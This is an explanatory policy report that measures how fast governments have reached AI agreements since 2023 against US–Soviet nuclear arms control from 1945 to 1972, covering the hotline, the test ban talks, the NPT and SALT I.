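# The pace of AI diplomacy since 2023 compared with early Cold War arms control

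## How the speed of diplomacy is measured

AI diplomacy is the effort by governments to reach understandings about how they develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of it has taken place since November 2023, when the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on the most advanced AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The early Cold War is an obvious comparison for the pace of these efforts. The United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years, from 1945 to 1972, to get from the first atomic bomb to the first agreed limits on their long-range missiles.

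Whether states have moved faster or slower on AI than they did on nuclear weapons depends heavily on what one counts. The hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis, is one example. *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), dates the American proposal to 12 December 1962 and the signature to 20 June 1963, about six months later. Counted from the first atomic test, the same agreement took almost eighteen years. A comparison therefore needs fixed terms and a stated start date for each count. Judging whether either pace is fast enough also requires a measure of how far the technology moved during the negotiations.

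### Kinds of agreement

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they may build. For example, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give advance notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. According to Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the Act brought the idea into diplomatic language. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 lexicon from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that preparations for defence and for attack look alike from outside, and a state that cannot tell them apart may feel pressed to strike first. Advance notice reduces that doubt without limiting the size of either army.

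A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments that creates no legal duty and includes no means of checking compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy among the non-binding texts that the US State Department has reported to Congress. Governments like such texts partly because they are quick to conclude. In 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that non-binding texts allow political commitments with few procedural requirements.

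A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that states are legally obliged to follow once it is in force. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons committed not to acquire them. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. Under the US rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the country's federal regulations, the parties must intend to be legally bound, so a political commitment alone does not qualify. The hotline agreement was called a "memorandum of understanding", a name governments also give to non-binding papers. But the US government printed it in its treaty series, where the entry for *Direct communications link* (1963) records that it entered into force on the day of signature.

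Arms control means agreed limits on the weapons or capabilities that states may develop, test, hold or use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, is a clear case. Many writers use the term more broadly. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article in the journal *Operations Research*, described it as collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less costly, and doubted that it must always reduce the level of arms. The UN lexicon counts confidence-building measures as a form of arms control and calls the hotline the first US–Soviet arms control agreement. On the day the hotline agreement was signed, President Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

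The narrow sense of arms control is better for comparing speeds. The wide sense counts both a telegraph link and a ceiling on missiles as arms control, so a comparison based on it would miss the nine years between them. The narrow sense also fits how Lonergan (2026) classifies the US–China agreement of September 2026 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She treats the agreement as confidence-building because it would not restrain what either country builds and has no means of verification or enforcement.

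"Confidence-building measure" and "arms control" describe what an agreement does, while "political declaration" and "binding agreement" describe its legal weight, so two of these terms can apply to the same agreement. The hotline memorandum was both a confidence-building measure and a binding agreement because, once signed, it obliged both governments to keep the link in continuous working order.

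Whether confidence-building measures lead to limits is disputed. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, argues that such measures suit a fast-moving technology because they need fewer parties, do not stake a country's full credibility, and can start small and grow into formal rules. It also notes that states can discard them more easily. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Puscas reports, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, have insisted that confidence-building must not replace binding law, while Türkiye has favoured a step-by-step approach that starts with confidence-building. Britain responded in 2023 that a treaty alone would not be enough either, since states would still need such measures to put it into practice. The UN lexicon calls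 the stepping-stone idea an established tenet of arms control, but warns that nobody can tell without knowing the circumstances whether rivals will find these measures easier to agree on. A fair score should therefore count a hotline as a measure in its own right and not as partial progress toward a treaty.

### A scale of six steps

The scale below runs from the first meeting to limits that each side can check.

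| Step | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First official talks | Government delegations meet on the subject itself | US–China talks on AI, Geneva, May 2024 |
| 2. Joint declaration | Governments state a shared intention in public | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 |
| 3. Agreed channel | Governments agree to set up a line for warnings or crises | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 |
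| 4. Working channel | The line can carry messages | Satellite hotline, January 1978 |
| 5. Binding agreement | A legal duty is in force | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 |
| 6. Verified limits | A limit is in force, with agreed means of checking it | ABM Treaty, 1972 |

The steps need not come in this order. The hotline memorandum reached the third and fifth steps on the same day, before the line itself worked. The steps also differ in importance, so a total of "four out of six" would mean little. It matters more which steps have dates and how far apart those dates are. Agreements between the two leading rivals also need separate dates from agreements among many states, because a text that a hundred governments sign may not change relations between the two strongest.

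States can also lose diplomatic progress. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. May 2024 remains the date of the first talks, but a later meeting on the same subject counts as a restart, and the record should include the months in between.

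An announcement and a working mechanism have separate dates, which readers of news reports can easily miss. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) obliged the two governments to set up their link "as soon as technically feasible" but set no deadline. Later upgrades show how much delay such wording can allow. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 September 1971 to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and according to FAS the circuits came into operation in January 1978, more than six years later. A survey of the years 1945 to 1972 would therefore include the satellite link if it counted signed agreements, but not if it counted working equipment. The next upgrade was faster. President Reagan proposed a fax capability in May 1983, the two sides signed an agreement in July 1984, and the machines were working in 1986. The US–China incident channel reached the third step in September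 2026, and the fourth should likewise be dated separately.

Binding agreements have a similar gap between signature and entry into force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States may sign an agreement well before it becomes binding, and that some signed agreements never become binding. This report therefore dates the fifth step by entry into force and also lists the date of signature.

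The start of a negotiation can be as hard to date as its end. In April 1962, eight months before the proposal that led to the hotline, the United States asked for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. But the request was part of a draft treaty on general disarmament, and that July the Soviet Union tied its own version to the rest of its disarmament programme. The December proposal allowed states to take up the measures separately. The hotline took 14 months to agree counting from April, or six counting from December. The six-month figure is more informative about negotiating speed because it starts with an offer that the other side could accept without agreeing to wider disarmament, though it leaves out the earlier, less successful attempts.

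The sixth step is verification, which means establishing whether the parties keep to what they agreed. The UN lexicon divides it into monitoring, analysis of the information collected, and a judgement on compliance, which the states themselves make. Experts disagree on how thorough verification must be. Catching every breach requires intrusive inspection, but much less is needed to catch only those large enough to threaten someone. To meet this step on the scale, an agreement needs only to provide some means of checking, such as inspectors or satellites, which a political declaration does not.

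### Where the count begins

Comparing the speed of diplomacy in the two periods requires a starting date for each. For nuclear weapons, two good candidates are July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic device, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested one. For AI, the candidates are November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and November 2023, when the Bletchley summit took place.

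The result depends heavily on which starting event is used. In whole calendar months, the hotline agreement came 215 months after the first American test and 166 months after the first Soviet one. The US–China incident channel, at the same step of the scale, came 46 months after ChatGPT's release and 34 months after the Bletchley summit. AI diplomacy appears 6.3 times faster in the comparison most favorable to it, 34 months against 215, and 3.6 times faster in the least favorable, 46 months against 166.

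The comparison is fairer when the two dates mark similar events. July 1945 and November 2022 each mark the arrival of a technology that governments could no longer ignore. August 1949 and November 2023 each mark a point when both main rivals had a visible stake: the Soviet Union had a bomb, and China attended the same summit as the United States. The first pair gives a ratio of 4.7 and the second 4.9, so the choice of pair matters little as long as dates from different pairs are not combined.

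Neither pair of starting dates matches exactly. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 marks a rise in public attention more than a technical first. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 is the odder match because it was itself diplomacy, so counting from it leaves out the time governments took to start, which is part of what the comparison is meant to detect. The first nuclear test (July 1945) and ChatGPT's release therefore make the better main pair, with the first Soviet test (August 1949) and Bletchley as a check.

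### Counting in doublings

Calendar months measure how long diplomats took. They do not show how much changed in the meantime, and a year in which a technology hardly moves leaves more room for negotiation than a year in which it doubles twice. The number of doublings elapsed corrects for this:

doublings elapsed = interval ÷ doubling time

The interval is the time between two diplomatic events. The doubling time is how long a quantity, such as the number of warheads or the length of task an AI model can complete, takes to double. Over the interval, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings.

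Suppose 28 months pass between two steps. If the quantity doubles every 7 months, it doubles 28 ÷ 7 = 4 times in that period and grows 2⁴ = 16-fold. With a doubling time of 14 months, it doubles twice and grows fourfold. With a doubling time of 4 months, it doubles seven times and grows 128-fold. The measured doubling times for AI need close attention because growth depends on them exponentially, so a modest error in the doubling time produces a large error in the growth.

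Dividing the elapsed time by a single doubling time assumes a steady pace. If the pace changes, the number of doublings is the sum of each period's length divided by its own doubling time. For example, 14 months at a doubling time of 7 months, followed by 14 months at 3.5, gives 2 + 4 = 6 doublings, or 64-fold growth, compared with 16-fold if the doubling time had stayed at 7 months. When the starting and ending counts are known, as with warheads, no doubling time is needed. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one, so a rise from 1,000 warheads to 8,000 is three doublings, even if the pace varied in between.

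Counting doublings shows how far a technology has advanced since negotiators last agreed on something, but not how much more dangerous it has become. A rise from 2 bombs to 64 and a rise from 1,000 to 32,000 are both five doublings, yet few people would call them equally alarming. A doubling in the length of task that an AI model can handle has no fixed equivalent in bombs. The number of doublings since an agreement matters more for some agreements than for others. A limit written around the strongest AI models of one year may be badly out of date four doublings later. A hotline stays useful for longer, since it can carry the same warning whether each side has a hundred warheads or ten thousand.

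## From the first bomb to the first US–Soviet agreements, 1945 to 1963

In December 1945, five months after the first American nuclear test, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed that the new United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy. They announced this in a communiqué on 27 December. The first two steps on the scale, official talks and a joint declaration, took less than half a year. The third, an agreed channel between Washington and Moscow, took another seventeen and a half years.

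### The Baruch Plan

The Soviets' readiness to cooperate in Moscow surprised the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviets asked for one change, that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

American policy took shape almost as quickly. On 7 January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, was asked to draft a policy on international control. It sent Byrnes the Acheson–Lilienthal report on 17 March, 69 days later. The report proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the main facilities and materials for making atomic weapons. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised several presidents, to negotiate on the basis of the report. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no country could veto, and presented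 the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards. For the next six months, Washington would not give up its bombs before controls existed, and Moscow would not give up its veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, 200 days after Baruch's speech. Token debate went on into 1948, but the Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947.

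### Slow progress in the 1950s

The next proposal that ended in an agreement came almost seven years after that vote. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and both countries had exploded hydrogen devices. On 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Seventy states signed the agency's Statute on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). That was 1,053 days, or nearly three years, after the speech.

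The Statute entered into force another 276 days later, on 29 July 1957, and the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened its first General Conference in Vienna that October, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). The Statute bound both superpowers but did not limit their weapons.

Proposals to reduce the fear of surprise attack fared worse. The Soviet Union was the first to suggest specific safeguards, in 1954, according to FAS. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Soviet leaders refused because they saw the flights as spying. Governments did not sign a treaty based on the idea until March 1992, more than 36 years later, and the treaty took almost ten more years to enter into force. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in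 late 1958 for a conference on surprise attack, but it ended without a conclusive result. The first US–Soviet agreement to deal with any part of the problem was the hotline, nine years after the Soviet proposal of 1954.

The Antarctic Treaty went better. On 2 May 1958, the United States invited eleven other countries to negotiate. Their representatives held 60 preparatory meetings in Washington between June 1958 and October 1959, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*, and the formal conference then took less than seven weeks. Part of the delay was over the conference's opening date. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* shows that an American official was still trying to get the Soviet ambassador to agree on a date a year after the invitation.

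The twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, 578 days after the invitation. It took effect 570 days later, on 23 June 1961, once all of them had ratified it. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets each party send observers to inspect the others' stations. By this report's definition it is a verified limit, the sixth step on the scale, and it took effect eleven years before the ABM Treaty. But it covers a continent where neither superpower kept weapons, so neither had to give any up or admit inspectors to its own territory.

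### The test ban talks and the moratorium, 1955 to 1961

The longest negotiation of the period was about nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. It spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat and made testing a worldwide public issue. The Soviet Union included an end to tests in its disarmament proposals of May 1955. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department account, treats those proposals as the start of efforts to negotiate a ban.

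Nearly three years of stalemate followed, until the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its own tests. That spring Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study whether they could detect violations of a ban. The resulting Conference of Experts met in Geneva over the summer and finished its report on 21 August. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, 70 days after his offer, and all three countries carried out last-minute tests in the interval.

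The scientists had finished in one summer, but the diplomats who took over from them were still at work almost five years later. The scientists had left open who would staff the control posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. The American delegation then reopened the technical questions too, with new data suggesting that small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviet delegation saw this as an attempt to prevent agreement. Burr and Montford add that the new American estimate turned out to be wrong.

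By the spring of 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted a ban on all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which they would pause temporarily. They still had to agree on how many inspections each country would allow per year and how long the pause would last, and they left both questions for a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The two governments did not come as close to a treaty again for more than three years.

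The moratorium held for about 34 months without a signed agreement. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over West Berlin. Within 60 days it carried out 30 atmospheric tests, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks.

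American accounts disagree on whether the Soviet tests of 1961 broke a commitment. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of its published arms control documents for 1961 to 1963, describes the Soviet Union as having broken a joint moratorium. The National Academies point out that Eisenhower had formally ended the American commitment at the close of 1959, while promising to announce any new tests in advance, so there was no moratorium to break in 1961. The dispute is hard to settle because the commitment consisted of separate public statements. The moratorium took effect 70 days after Eisenhower's offer, faster than any other restraint of the period. For nearly three years it also stopped underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not.

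### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

The test ban talks adjourned in January 1962 and resumed in March in a larger forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered a choice between two treaties. One would ban all tests and require inspections. The other would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Soviet delegation rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it allowed testing to continue.

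Two months later the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the end of the crisis shows that their leaders soon turned to arms control. On 28 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he wished to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied the same day that they should give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban.

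During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had also sometimes taken many hours to arrive, as Miller (2020) describes in *Nuclear Hotlines*, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had to interpret two contradictory letters from Khrushchev. Officials had suggested a direct link as early as 1958, without success. The United States proposed one on 12 December 1962, 45 days after the crisis ended. The Soviet Union accepted 114 days later, on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations took another 76 days to settle the details. They signed on 20 June, 190 days after the proposal.

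The details of the *Memorandum of Understanding* were mostly about equipment. Under its annex, each country supplied the other with four sets of telegraph machines in its own language and a year's worth of spare parts. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, so the receiving side had to translate. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines for its end of the line.

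The link went into service on 30 August 1963, 71 days after signature. According to a short history by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, the American operators that day sent a test sentence about a quick brown fox, chosen because it used every letter, followed by the ten digits. The reply came in Russian and showed that the Soviet machines worked too. Messages crossed some 10,000 miles of cable in minutes. The link used telex, which was already old-fashioned by then, and not a red telephone, as DW notes. The familiar equipment probably helps explain why this link entered service so much sooner after signature than the later satellite link.

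### Three inspections or seven

While the hotline talks progressed, the same governments failed to agree on a full test ban. The seismographs of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The two sides disagreed about how many visits to allow each year. In April 1961 the United States had asked for 12 to 20 and the Soviet Union had offered three, but Moscow withdrew its offer later that year.

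After the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev returned to the idea of inspections, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side understood that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and on 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to accept. Dean insisted that the only numbers he had mentioned were eight to ten. Kennedy passed on this correction in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), sent on 28 December 1962, and said he had hoped for a matching Soviet move. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only for the sake of agreement.

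By 15 April the Western request was down to seven inspections. In a joint letter of that date, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called the gap between the Soviet offer of three and the Western request for seven real but "not … impossible to resolve". According to the letter, the Soviet Union wanted to fix the number first and thought that the rest would follow easily, while Britain and the United States wanted to settle how an inspection would work before they committed to a number.

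Five inspections was an obvious compromise, but neither leader proposed it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, while Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three, according to the National Academies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both sides' figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, since neither came from a seismologist. Even a deal on five might not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to place on Soviet soil (three versus eight to ten) and how inspectors would travel and work.

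Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections altogether on 2 July 1963, 195 days after his December letter. The hotline took almost exactly as long to go from proposal to signature. Semyon Tsarapkin, who signed the hotline memorandum for Moscow, was also one of the two Soviet officials Khrushchev sent to discuss inspections in January. The two negotiations took place in the same period and forum and involved some of the same people, so a general thaw in relations cannot explain why only the hotline talks succeeded. One difference was that the hotline required no foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

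### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The joint letter of April had also suggested sending senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev agreed, and Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. When Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 2 July, he also said he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which he had refused until that spring.

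The talks opened on 15 July 1963, with Averell Harriman negotiating for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. The Soviet side accepted the Western draft of August 1962 with two exceptions, according to the State Department, and the negotiators resolved both on the third day. The United States dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw. Gromyko, Harriman and Hailsham initialled the text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature.

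How long the treaty took depends on the starting point. It was signed three weeks after the Moscow talks opened, 343 days after the Western draft, four years and nine months after the first Geneva talks began, and more than eight years after the Soviet proposal of May 1955. The draft is the best match for the hotline's start date, because it was a standalone proposal that Moscow could accept, and in the end largely did. But counting from the draft makes the negotiations look somewhat faster than they were, because the United States had already suggested a limited ban in 1959 and 1961, as Burr and Montford note.

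The treaty was the first binding limit on the superpowers' own weapons programmes, which makes it the first US–Soviet arms control agreement in the narrow sense. It does not reach the sixth step on the scale because it included no agreed means of verification, although each side could detect forbidden tests with its own instruments. It also left out underground tests, which had caused most of the difficulty in the negotiations. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty benefited public health by ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but that it also helped both countries keep developing weapons by making underground tests routine. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

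### An uneven record

The table gives the dates and intervals in days. For the hotline, the last two columns refer to the working link.

| Proposal | Proposed | Signed | Days to signature | In force or working | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | Never | – | – | – |
| IAEA Statute | 8 December 1953 | 26 October 1956 | 1,053 | 29 July 1957 | 276 |
| Open Skies | July 1955 | Not until 1992 | – | – | – |
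| Antarctic Treaty | 2 May 1958 | 1 December 1959 | 578 | 23 June 1961 | 570 |
| Testing moratorium | 22 August 1958 | No signed text | – | 31 October 1958 | – |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 27 August 1962 | 5 August 1963 | 343 | 10 October 1963 | 66 |
| Hotline | 12 December 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 190 | 30 August 1963 | 71 |

Washington and Moscow joined two of these agreements in the seventeen years before the Cuban missile crisis, both alongside many other states. They signed two more in the 281 days after it, 46 days apart. An average of one agreement every four or five years would therefore not describe either period.

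Miller makes a good case that the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline agreement. The idea had made no progress since 1958, and the crisis suddenly made it look attractive and feasible. The crisis explains the test ban less well, because Khrushchev went on rejecting a limited treaty for months afterward. Burr and Montford give weight to private messages between the leaders, Kennedy's June speech, and Moscow's worsening quarrel with China, which Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate. Both agreements also drew on proposals that predated the crisis, so negotiators had little to invent once their leaders were willing.

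Other confrontations set arms control back. The U-2 affair ended the most promising test ban talks of the Eisenhower years, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis. Of the three major US–Soviet confrontations between 1960 and 1962, only the Cuban missile crisis was followed by a series of agreements.

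## From the hotline to the first limits on missiles, 1963 to 1972

By October 1963 the hotline was working and the Limited Test Ban Treaty was in force, but neither limited the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union were building. The first such limits came on 26 May 1972, almost nine years (3,263 days) after the hotline memorandum. In the meantime, the two governments concluded treaties with many other states on outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons. They also spent nearly three years trying to start talks about missiles.

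### The Outer Space Treaty

On 22 September 1960 Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that states apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to outer space. The Soviet Union refused to treat space separately from general disarmament or from the closing of American missile bases abroad. Moscow dropped the link to the bases after the test ban, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. On 19 September 1963 Gromyko told the Assembly that his government wanted an agreement to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. The American delegate replied that the United States had no intention of putting them there. Within 28 days of Gromyko's speech, the Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.

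That resolution was in effect a political declaration, and a binding text took another 39 months. There was no draft to negotiate until 16 June 1966, when the two governments each submitted one. The United States soon accepted the wider Soviet version, which covered all of space and not only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, 225 days after the drafts and 2,318 days after Eisenhower's speech. It entered into force that October.

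The treaty forbids its parties to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, and it bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon. Parties may visit each other's stations there. The treaty provides no way to verify the ban on weapons in orbit, but American officials had already judged in 1963 that their own tracking systems could detect launches and orbiting devices. As in Antarctica, neither superpower had to give up weapons it had already deployed.

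### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons on 17 October 1958, as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* notes. The General Assembly unanimously approved a version calling for an international agreement on 4 December 1961. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, had worked on it at the UN for four years. His main obstacle, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, was NATO's interest in sharing nuclear weapons among its members.

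The same issue then held up the treaty. The United States was discussing a jointly run nuclear force with its allies, and the Soviet Union rejected any text that allowed one because it believed the force would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* describes this as the main obstacle for three years. Washington submitted a draft on 17 August 1965 and Moscow submitted its own five weeks later, but the two sides did not move closer until their negotiators began private talks in the autumn of 1966. By the end of that year they had tentatively agreed on the core of the treaty, under which nuclear states would not hand over nuclear weapons and other states would not acquire them.

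Negotiations with other governments took up much of the remaining eighteen months. NATO allies wanted to know how the treaty would affect their defence arrangements. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and they wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament in return. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed the treaty when it opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 3,545 days after the Irish proposal and 1,049 days after the American draft. The US Senate put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August, and the treaty did not enter into force until 5 March 1970, 612 days after signature.

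The Non-Proliferation Treaty reaches the sixth step on the scale because IAEA inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. But neither the limit nor the compulsory inspections applied to the superpowers, which accepted only a duty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament for their own arsenals.

### Nearly three years to open the missile talks

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear weapons, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and the defences against them. This was the first attempt to separate these weapons from plans for general disarmament, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, but it failed. President Johnson tried again in a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967.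 Kosygin replied 37 days later that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", according to the State Department, and Johnson announced the reply on 2 March.

No talks followed that year. The State Department's Office of the Historian attributes the Soviet delay to Kosygin's wish, when the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, instead connects the Soviet change of mind in 1968 with the number of strategic weapons the Soviet Union had by then. The two explanations are compatible. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union kept building them, so waiting improved Moscow's bargaining position.

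Kosygin agreed in June 1968 to hold talks, and both governments announced the agreement on 1 July, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, suggested that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September and that the governments announce the date on 22 August. The Soviet leadership apparently approved his letter on 18 August. Two days later Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the White House shelved its plans.

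Johnson kept seeking a summit into the last weeks of his presidency. In late November his defence secretary, Clark Clifford, urged him to go ahead because President-elect Richard Nixon's team might need a year to prepare. Nixon let Moscow know that he objected, and the idea lapsed in December. The Soviet foreign ministry offered talks on 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, but his administration first conducted a long review of strategy and verification. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, about when Clifford had estimated.

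The talks opened 413 days after the date Kosygin had suggested, and 301 of those days fell after Nixon's inauguration. So although the invasion explains why the talks did not start in 1968, the change of government in Washington accounts for more of the delay. The talks opened 1,031 days after Johnson's letter and took another 921 days to finish.

### What SALT limited

The negotiators first disagreed about which weapons to discuss. The Soviet side wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have included American bombers in Europe but not Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The American side wanted to count only intercontinental systems. The Soviet delegation then proposed limiting missile defences alone and leaving offensive weapons for later. The American side refused because it saw little point in restricting defences while offensive weapons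 grew without limits. Exchanges between the two countries' leaders ended the deadlock. On 20 May 1971, 549 days into the talks, the governments announced that they would work out a permanent treaty on missile defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. They needed another 372 days to settle the terms.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. For five years, the Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and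 the Soviet Union up to 950, but each could add them only by dismantling older launchers. Both agreements entered into force on 3 October 1972.

The 1972 missile agreements set the first verified limits on the superpowers' main nuclear weapons. Each country would check the other through "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it. Neither country had to admit inspectors, so the negotiators avoided the dispute that had defeated a full test ban in 1963.

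Both arsenals grew during the SALT I talks. According to FAS, the Soviet land-based force rose from around 1,000 intercontinental missiles at the start of the talks to around 1,500 at the end. Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled over the same period. The United States added no launchers but was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each strike a separate target. Because the Interim Agreement counted launchers, both sides could keep adding warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a working paper on the talks, calls the failure to stop MIRVs a mistake by Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger.

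### The small measures of 1971 and 1972

Early in SALT, the delegations found they shared a concern about accidental war and set up two working groups on it. One produced the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State), which both governments signed on 30 September 1971 and which took effect the same day. It is the closest Cold War counterpart to the US–China incident channel. Each side had to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also had to warn the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or any unidentified object on its missile warning systems, that could create a risk of war. Each had to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages would go over the hotline.

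The second group dealt with the hotline, because officials worried that its cable and radio circuits might be unreliable or fail in a crisis. Under the upgrade agreement, also signed on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union would each provide a satellite circuit, with several terminals in each country. The accident agreement could start at once because it added duties to an existing line, while the satellite circuits took more than six years.

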